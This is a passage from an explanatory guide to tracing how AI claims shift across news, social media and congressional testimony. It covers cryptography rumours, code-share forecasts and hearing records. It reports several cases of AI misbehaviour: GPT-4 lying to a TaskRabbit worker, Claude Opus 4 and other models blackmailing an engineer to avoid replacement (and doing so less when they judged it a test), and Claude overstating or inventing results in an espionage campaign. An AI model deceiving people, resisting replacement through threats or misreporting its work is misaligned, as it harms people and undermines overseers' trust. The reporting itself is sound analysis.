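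| Anthropic | Leaders' estimate, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | By June 2026 |
| "Major AI companies" | Amodei's essay, no method given | "Most" | June 2026 |

Anthropic says in a footnote that its two 2026 figures differ because the 90% includes throwaway scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged into its products and systems. It calls the lower figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Claude's true share of merged code could be above 90%, but the published figure doesn't show this, and it dates from eight months after the forecast's last deadline.

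Amodei's prediction was wrong about code in general. Microsoft and Google were at about a third of the predicted share with at most five months left, and in June 2026 Amodei claimed only "most" of the code, and only at AI companies. The prediction was right or nearly right about Anthropic, though perhaps late. People who dismissed it as a fantasy in September 2025 missed how quickly Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was growing, from a few percent to more than 80% in 15 months.

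The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure the share of work done by AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Clark and Favaro warn that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The opening of their article gives the eightfold figure without this warning and uses the average for 2021 to 2025 as the baseline instead of 2024.

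### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet this goal.

Readers need a breakdown by task to check a label like "intern", because some interns run experiments unsupervised and others need help all day. For example, a hypothetical company could announce an automated intern and report that its agents independently complete 40% of the half-day research tasks staff give them, up from 30% six months earlier. It could also report that they succeed 85% of the time at checking data and 15% of the time at designing experiments.

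Readers can use these figures instead of the job title. They show how the company's internal agents perform without help, compared with its agents six months earlier. Without a success rate for actual interns on the same tasks, though, readers can't tell from the figures whether the label is accurate. Someone who expects an intern to finish most half-day tasks alone would call 40% a failure, while someone who expects to check an intern's work every time might be impressed.

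The 40% also covers only work that researchers chose to hand over, so it overstates how much of all research the agents could do if researchers hand over mainly what they expect the agents to manage. The rise from 30% understates the agents' improvement if researchers set harder tasks as the agents get better. The two rates for particular kinds of work are probably more useful for deciding what to delegate. A manager could reasonably let an agent check the data and still have a person design the experiment.

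Altman's announcement lacked a test of this kind, but it was more careful than Weil's post because Altman set a date for the goal and acknowledged that OpenAI might fail to meet it. An official who shortens the announcement to "OpenAI will have an automated research intern" omits both the date and the possibility of failure.

### Words with several meanings

"Open" and "found" caused trouble because different readers can understand them differently, and "intern" could easily do the same. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that such words are common in AI and benefit the people who use them. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. In their account, it becomes strategic when a term suggests a rich everyday meaning to the public but the speaker can retreat to a narrow technical one if challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting".

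"Reasoning" is one of LaCroix and colleagues' best examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a well-known research paper, defined a "chain of thought" as a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title uses the word without quotation marks. Later technical reports, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, used the phrase "reasoning capabilities", which LaCroix and colleagues think meant better scores on standard tests. Engineers can read the phrase that way, but legislators take it as a description of a mind.

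"AGI", or artificial general intelligence, also has several meanings. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could pass this economic test without resembling a person. Many people take "AGI" to mean a machine with a human-like mind, and others reserve it for something that can do everything a person can. Two executives who disagree about whether AGI is two years away may be forecasting different things.

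When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert. "PhD-level" can mean that a model matches people with doctorates on written questions such as those in GPQA, or, more broadly, that it can do original research, which is what people get doctorates for. The Erdős posts two months later seemed to support the broader claim, but Bloom's correction removed that support. In 2026 the unit distance result provided much stronger evidence for it, at least in mathematics.

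LaCroix and colleagues count a use of these words as strategic if its misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely means the technical sense. This definition is easier to apply because nobody has to prove intent, but it is also very broad, since almost any familiar word that scientists borrow will foreseeably mislead someone. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that metaphors have helped science, as when "reward" and "learning" were shared between psychology, computing and brain research, and that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history.

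A more serious objection is that literal technical terms can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues recommend them because they assume that everyday words credit AI systems with more than they can do, but literal terms can convey too little. Calling the unit distance counterexample a sequence of statistically likely words describes the mechanism correctly but gives a minister no idea of what the system achieved. As models improve, some everyday words may become more accurate than the narrow definitions that once corrected them. LaCroix and colleagues might reply that "solved an open problem" conveys the achievement without any claim about thinking. That seems right, and it favours describing what the system did over using either vocabulary.

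A reader can replace the ambiguous word with each of its possible meanings in turn. If the company's document supports the sentence with only one of them, that is the meaning to pass on.

### Share sales and competition

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Taylor mentioned the coming sale when doubting Amodei's essay. Anthropic does have a financial interest in such predictions, because investors pay more for a company they expect to build something like Powerful AI within two years.

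But the sale doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay or whether he is right. He had been making similar forecasts for years, and in the essay he also argues for compulsory outside testing and for giving the government power to block models, including Anthropic's own. Such rules could cost the company money, but they could also burden rivals or reassure investors that the company is responsible. One could find a self-interested motive for nearly anything he might have said, or for staying silent about the risks.

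Critics also face competitive pressure. Demis Hassabis, who called the Erdős episode "embarrassing", runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, but they were right that the claim was false.

People with nothing to sell also mistake solved problems for open ones. On Christmas morning 2025, ten days before their success with Problem 728, Barreto and Price thought GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Barreto announced the solution on Bloom's site as possibly the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto acknowledged the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

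## Following a claim through the news and social media

A widely repeated claim can exist in hundreds of versions, and most people who pass it on have read only one or two. To see how it changed, a reader needs the earliest version available. They can look for it by following links back from one article to the next and by searching for an unusual word or number from the claim, which often turns up older uses. The reader then puts the later versions in date order and fills in a claim record for each. For each condition on the claim, they mark the first version that omits it. Finally, they look for corrections and check whether the people who spread the claim also shared the corrections.

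Dates need the most care, because people retelling a claim tend to write "over the weekend" or "last week". Official statements usually have a date at the top. On X, the long number at the end of a post's address encodes the time of posting, and free online tools can decode it. The publication date also limits what a writer could have known, so it isn't a fault if an article published on Tuesday leaves out an announcement made on Wednesday.

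Headlines need a separate check because one article can have several. On 28 November 2026, Axios published *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). On social media, the headline was that title followed by the words "too dangerous to publish", while the headline on the Axios page was "AI's assault on the impossible".

### The encryption rumours of November 2026

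The Axios article came out while a rumour was spreading that AI had broken the encryption protecting much of the internet. RSA, one of the main encryption methods, is secure only if nobody can quickly split very large numbers into their prime factors. A big enough quantum computer could do this, though nobody has built one. Organisations are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist one. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had a result about lattices, but by the end of the month many people believed that an AI company had broken RSA.

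- 16 November: Anthropic privately shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts that the public had not yet heard of. The date comes from CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The US government received drafts too, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.
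- Week of 23 November: Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a popular blog, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces the story to this post.
- 26 November: *Nature* published an article about a possible breakthrough, which Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, describes as speculation.
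- 29 November: At 08:29 UTC Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website. About nine hours later Elon Musk replied to a claim that an AI company might have broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Musk had "heard this from a few people".
- 30 November: At 10:57 UTC the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. In the afternoon Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the RSA claim. Late that day, US time, Anthropic published four papers, and CIRG's statement has the same date.
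- 2 December: US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which they did not describe.
- 3 December: Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that a separate discovery existed. The US standards agency, NIST, stated that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Accounts of this sequence differ. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours had been building for two weeks. Knodel says ten days and Otto says a weekend, perhaps because they were counting from different events. Knodel also mentions the link to CIRG's site straight after the *Nature* article and puts Anthropic's release "a day later", so a hurried reader could conclude that the papers came out on 27 November, three days before they did.

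### What Anthropic had found

An unreleased Claude model produced the results. One of the four papers describes a way to attack certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. The attack runs only on a quantum computer, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less structure to exploit.

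CIRG gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Computer scientists call this running time quasi-polynomial, and the result excited them because quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than exponential time. But a growth rate alone doesn't determine how many steps an attack takes at a particular size. Suppose, with invented constants, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

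| n | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |

The new attack overtakes the old one when n is somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use an n of 256, and their stronger versions add components instead of increasing n. CIRG, which called the real attack's scale "galactic", also estimated that it would need far more computation than the best existing methods. Even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

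### How a lattice result became an RSA rumour

Little public evidence supported the rumour at first. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists the clues people had: vague social media posts by employees of AI companies, researchers who said they had seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. Aaronson's post was the most quotable of the early sources. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Aaronson predicted in it that some of the new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", and much of the early talk looks like a misreading of the post.

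Aaronson's post was a prediction about unspecified systems, based on what his sources had told him. As Musk and others spread the story, it became a rumour that AI had already found a fast way to factor large numbers. On 28 November, The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) attributed the belief in "bombshell" revelations to "leading experts", turning one expert's post into a general opinion.

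Reactions to the rumour then began to look like evidence for it. Germany's agency was responding to public claims about RSA-2048, and told Reuters that it would give no assessment until it had finished its review. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, described this correctly. The longer headline on Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) ended "German Cybersecurity Agency Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", but the agency had issued no such warning. Readers could easily take the agency's review as support for the rumour that had prompted it. Musk's post also added little evidence, because his "few people" may have been repeating the same rumour.

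A reporter's summary can also become more certain from one day to the next. On 29 November, Otto (2026) wrote in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that a *Guardian* story had described rumours and noted that no company had confirmed them. The next day, Otto wrote that the *Guardian* had reported that AI labs "were sitting on significant cryptography findings". Anthropic had published its papers by then, so the second version probably seemed safe, but Otto was attributing a stronger claim to the *Guardian* than the day before.

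CIRG formed to give sober advice about advances in code-breaking, but its arrival made the speculation worse. On 29 November its website listed well-known cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming", with no subject given. An Anthropic employee shared the link to it. Weis wrote the same day that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that nobody should take the post as an announcement. But people read the existence of coordination "as evidence of catastrophe", as Knodel puts it.

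People who guessed that news was coming were right. Members of CIRG had unpublished results from Anthropic, and the forthcoming statement was about those results. But the page was empty except for 21 distinguished names, so people understandably guessed the subject themselves. CIRG's statement was careful and clear when it appeared, so the trouble came from showing people the page before there was anything to read.

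The corrections reached some of the same audience. Tangermann's article on 30 November mentions the "mysterious link" but not the clarification Weis had posted the day before, or Kobeissi's statement that morning that the result did not concern RSA. Later that day, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the news might have nothing to do with RSA. It links to the first article, which doesn't link back. The first article does link to the CIRG page, which was empty at the time and now contains the statement, so readers who follow that link will find the correction by chance.

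Constantin (2026) covered Kobeissi's post the same day and represented it better, but still changed it. The article's social media headline was *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, while its title for search engines called the result "real but theoretical". Someone who saw only the social media headline would have found little reassurance in it.

### What the calmer coverage left out

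After the papers appeared, most headlines reassured readers. Martin's headline on 1 December reported cryptographers as saying that the discovery "is not a threat". Woollacott's (2026) headline the next day was *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre). These headlines were accurate enough for someone deciding whether to continue moving away from RSA, because CIRG and the NCSC both advised carrying on.

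Someone choosing encryption for records that must stay secret for 30 years needed more information. Anthropic had written that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", though it still ranked the two standards among the strongest available. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but did not know whether they would ever make the attack practical. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine methods based on different mathematics. Martin's article includes most of this, but not in the headline. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) shows that a short headline can at least include the most important condition, that the attack is theoretical.

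Specialists also dropped conditions. On 30 November, after the paper's title became public but before the paper was released, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", but added that the attack was apparently impractical. Two days later, Matishak and Martin (2026) summarised the research in *Feds* for readers who wanted to know what the US agencies were talking about. The table shows where four of the conditions in CIRG's statement were dropped.

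| Condition in CIRG's statement | Version without it |
|---|---|
| The attack needs a large quantum computer | Matishak and Martin: "a powerful model that could potentially attack so-called lattice cryptography" |
| It works on some versions of the two main structured-lattice problems | Aaronson: the two problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" |
| It falls short "at present", and improvements are likely | Woollacott's headline: "does not threaten" |
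| The supporting results concern unstructured lattices | Martin: the other three papers support "such lattice-based encryption systems", right after naming ML-KEM and ML-DSA |

The last of these is the easiest to miss. A reader of Martin's sentence could think that three out of four papers defended the standards that the fourth attacked.

A bigger problem with relying on the papers alone was that they might not cover every discovery. On 1 December, *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) called the talk of broken encryption irresponsible and argued that no useful quantum computer exists. This was a fair reply to anyone frightened by the lattice paper, but it would not apply to a discovery that needs no quantum computer. The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in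 use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

At first nobody outside the agencies could tell whether they meant Anthropic's papers. Martin (2026) reported on 3 December, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, that they did not. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. According to Zvi, press reports credited unpublished work at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

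Aaronson's vague post turned out to be closer to the truth than many of the articles that rejected it, but nobody had produced public evidence for the rumour about RSA. In guidance for the government's most sensitive systems, the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if it thought all RSA had been broken. The same guidance told operators to remove several other encryption methods as a precaution, without stating that anyone had broken them. Still, Martin's description of the RSA claims as "false" on 1 December was stronger than the evidence allowed, and "unsupported" would have been accurate then, as it is now.

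NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. The statement is therefore easy to misuse as an answer to the undisclosed discoveries.

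Soghoian also lists what well-placed people said in the absence of details. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (another common method) were affected. A software maintainer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might lie in certain elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack beats its promised security, even if nobody could carry out the attack. A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the advisories.

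These people may know more than they can say, but they are still guessing. By 7 December neither the agencies nor the companies had publicly identified the affected algorithms. An aide filling in a claim record would have to write "nothing" for system, conditions and comparison, and add nothing more to those lines. The aide could accurately tell a minister that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, that officials see no immediate and widespread threat, and that neither group has publicly said which methods are involved.

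### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Sometimes the problem starts with the earliest version of a claim. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 with a short account of a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers examined whether the model could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. One task required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors.

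In OpenAI's account, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Vice's headline was "GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human".

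GPT-4 could not use the TaskRabbit website itself. In June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the testers' fuller account and pointed out how much people had helped. A person had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and carried out its steps online. OpenAI's card also reported that the versions of GPT-4 tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own, a result that most retellings left out. Yuval Noah Harari still repeated the story in his 2024 book *Nexus*, as a warning about machines that manipulate people.

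Reporters who wrote that GPT-4 had hired a worker were following OpenAI's text quite closely. OpenAI described every action as the model's and didn't mention the person operating it, so a journalist who had only the system card could not have known about that person. As in the British health-news study, the exaggeration was already in the material reporters worked from.

It would be just as wrong to say that the humans did everything, because GPT-4 came up with the lie about poor eyesight itself. The test supports the claim that the model could invent a plausible excuse to get a task done, but not that it could find and hire people unaided. That limit applied in 2023. Current AI agents operate websites themselves, so citing it today as evidence that AI can't act on its own is a worse mistake than the one in the original headlines.

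### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often resorted to blackmail in one test. The testers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

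In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in 84% of runs where emails described the system replacing it as more capable and as sharing its values. It did so more often when the new system had different values. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

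TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both mentioned the threat of removal but left out the invented company, the planted affair and the lack of other options. TechCrunch's wording makes it sound as if this had happened to Anthropic's staff. Both articles explained that it was a test, but many people see only the headline.

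Anthropic is less to blame here than OpenAI was over TaskRabbit, since it described the set-up in the same passage as the result. But the 84% figure is easy to quote without the set-up. It is the share of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail in one scenario, which Anthropic had designed to draw out that behaviour, and it doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

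A month later Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 leading models from several companies in similar invented situations. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These results contradicted any claim that blackmail was peculiar to Claude. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It had also changed the scenario since the first test, so the rise from 84% to 96% doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 became more likely to blackmail.

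Many people dismissed the blackmail result as role-play, arguing that the model recognised a contrived story and played its part. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The role-play explanation would lead us to expect the opposite, although what a model writes about its situation is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour. The blackmail did occur in a test, which is a reason not to quote 84% as a real-world rate, but not a reason to assume that the real rate is zero.

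## Checking testimony to legislators

Testimony to a legislature is better documented than most news stories. In the US Congress, a witness sends the committee a written statement, summarises it aloud in about five minutes and answers members' questions. Members can send more questions afterwards, which the witness answers in writing for the record. Legislators, reporters and campaigners then quote whichever version they have.

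The written statement usually contains the most qualifications, because the witness has had time and help to prepare it. Witnesses tend to drop some of them from the oral summary and keep the conclusion. They improvise their answers to questions, so "could" easily becomes "will", though they may also correct a member's mistake. Answers for the record can be the most careful, but they appear at the back of a long volume that few people open. Members' quotations often omit the most qualifications, since a member may merge several witnesses' views into one.

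### Finding and comparing the versions

The committee's web page is the best place to start. For a July 2023 hearing on AI, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) links to each witness's statement and to the published record. That record, the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains the official transcript, but its plain-text version leaves out the written statements, where witnesses put the most conditions on their claims.

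Unofficial transcripts come out sooner but need checking. Four days after the hearing, Hendrix (2023) published one in *Transcript* in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says "I would not have found it philanthropic", where he had actually said "founded Anthropic". That mistake is easy to spot, but a missing "not" would be much harder to notice. Hendrix told readers to check quotations against the video.

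A reader can search the official transcript for a distinctive number or phrase from the claim. Searching for "2 to 3 years", for example, finds Amodei's forecast in his oral summary and in three later answers. The reader then needs to read each passage with the question before it and the next witness's reply.

A hearing record's contents list shows whether the record includes written answers. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 119-143*, from May 2025, lists about 15 pages of written answers from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to nine senators. The 2023 record lists none, although the committee accepted written questions for two weeks. At that hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei guessed "low double digits" and said he would need to follow up, but the contents list shows no follow-up.

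### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The team found that AI systems could supply some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei then made a forecast, which changed several times that afternoon.

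| Where | The forecast | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's written statement | A "substantial risk" that in 2–3 years AI can supply all the missing steps, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | Starting version |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal's opening remarks | "2 years" until some of the worst biological dangers, and "it may be shorter" | A risk became a timetable, and the third year disappeared |
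| Amodei's oral summary | The same risk and period, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" | He dropped the condition about guardrails |
| Amodei's answer to Blumenthal | Biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" | "Substantial risk" became "likely" |
| Amodei's last answer to Hawley | "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", unless something restrains AI systems | He added an earlier date and restored a condition |

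The condition about guardrails mattered to a committee considering legislation, because without it the forecast sounds like something that will happen whatever Congress does, rather than a reason to require safeguards. Amodei said straight afterwards that Anthropic had put protections into its own models, so an attentive listener could have worked out the condition. The change to "likely" is harder to defend. A 20% risk of a biological catastrophe is substantial, but "likely" normally means more than 50%.

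Blumenthal had read the statements in advance, so he was able to describe the two-year timeline before Amodei spoke, crediting it to "a number of you". Later he told the witnesses that they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei replied that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who spoke next, thought it could take a few years or a couple of decades. An aide who copied only the senator's remark would have attributed to Bengio a view that he qualified within minutes.

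Press reports also varied in certainty. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei feared this could happen "in as little as two years". That wording keeps "could" but gives only the near end of the range. Fox News reported that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons.

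An exact quotation can mislead too. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy quoted Amodei's forecast word for word, but began the quotation just after the sentences in which he explained how limited current systems were.

### What the senators could check

Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation", and his written statement gives some of the numbers behind it. He suggested measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grows by a factor of 2 to 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of about 2, while chip speed doubles every one to two years (a factor of 1.4 to 2 each year).

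slowest growth per year = 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7

fastest growth per year = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

Two years at the slow rate would make systems about 32 times as powerful by this measure, and three years at the fast rate would make them 8,000 times as powerful. But Amodei didn't say how much more power a model would need to go from supplying some of the steps unreliably to supplying all of them. Without that number, nobody can work out a date from the growth rates. Anthropic's experts may have had good reasons for choosing two to three years, but senators had to take the judgement on trust.

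Anthropic published more about the study the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The team had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a version of the model without the usual monitoring. The model gave accurate, expert-level information infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but often in others. Larger models were more capable, which is some reason to expect the problem to grow.

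Anthropic also wrote that a model without protections could speed up a bad actor's work compared with using only the internet, and make some new tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today" but "growing relatively fast". Amodei didn't use the word "small" in his written or his spoken testimony, though it would have been useful for the senators to hear. Anthropic was still planning to measure how much faster someone could work with a model than with a search engine, so it had no figure to give them.

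Anthropic withheld the tasks and scores because they were sensitive. That is reasonable for research on weapons, but it leaves outsiders with descriptions such as "an intensive study". The same project can accurately be described as six months of work or as 150 hours with experts, which is less than four weeks of full-time work for one person.

Amodei told the committee that the officials Anthropic had briefed "all" found the results disquieting. A senator couldn't judge from their reaction how strong the evidence was. Amodei also offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one, which would have been a better way to find out.

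### How the forecast turned out

The two-to-three-year mark fell between July 2025 and July 2026. Shortly before July 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported a small controlled study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Novices who had the model did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Experts who tested the model themselves reached mixed conclusions.

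In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with weapons, and in June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as able to give such help. Amodei was therefore right that the risk would soon be serious enough to need protections. But in the virus-protocol trial Anthropic reported in April, nobody produced a complete protocol, even with the safeguards off, and the published evidence doesn't show that AI can supply "all the missing pieces".

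He could still be right even if no large AI-assisted biological attack happened by then, because he was describing what might happen without guardrails, and companies had added them. The lack of an attack also wouldn't prove that the guardrails worked, since someone who could get the information might still fail in the laboratory or never try.

### Reassurance at the same hearing

Blumenthal also asked how close China was to the United States. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had visited China a month earlier and spoken to the main institutions working on general-purpose AI. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat China posed at the time. In his view, Chinese developers had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the leading American systems, but he said China clearly intended to lead the world.

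Blumenthal responded that it was "hard to produce a superhuman thinking machine if you don't allow humans to think". His reply turned Russell's observation about Chinese models in 2023 into a reason why China could not catch up. Russell had limited his assessment with the word "currently", and within two years Anthropic included the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in a study of 16 leading models. Russell may have been right about the systems he saw, but an official still repeating his assessment in 2025 would have been badly out of date.

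Amodei also gave some reassurance. When asked about AutoGPT, which gets chatbots to take actions on the internet, he said such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet". He saw no great danger from them so far, but thought they showed where the technology was going. Someone could have quoted the first half accurately and made it sound as if the head of an AI company considered AI agents harmless. About two years later, his company reported that hackers were using its agent to attack real organisations.

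### A largely automated espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September and blamed "with high confidence" on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

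Most people who repeated the story said that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, but they did not always agree on what the work was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Anthropic as writing that AI performed this share "of the campaign", while SecureWorld's *Anthropic* describes it as a share of the "intrusion lifecycle", from scouting a target to preparing stolen data for removal.

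Anthropic's full report applied the figure to tactical work, the hands-on steps of an attack. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scouting to an actual break-in. According to the announcement, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. If a model sends 5,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model has carried out 99.9% of the actions, but the operation still depends on the person. A percentage like Anthropic's is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of commands, hours or decisions.

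Anthropic also made a mistake about speed in the announcement, first reporting that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still far too fast for a person to match, but it is hundreds of times slower than the original figure. Anyone who quoted the first day's version in a briefing would have passed on the error.

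In the report, Anthropic added that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also makes the main figure harder to interpret, because a model can do 90% of the work and get much of it wrong.

Security specialists had other objections. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else does, according to Ars Technica reporting cited by PC Gamer. Others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders use to check for the same attacker. Their complaint was fair, because outsiders couldn't confirm the attack or who was behind it without these traces, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's account was false.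 The tests of Mythos Preview in 2026 made largely automated hacking much more plausible, but they involved a later model and can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

Congress took up the case within weeks. In late November Andrew Garbarino, the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, described it as a foreign adversary using a commercial AI system for nearly an entire cyber operation, with minimal human involvement. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December. Garbarino's description was close to Anthropic's, but "an entire cyber operation" would normally include choosing the targets, which people had done. Legislators could do little to check either description, because all the public evidence came from Anthropic.

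### The claim about classified systems

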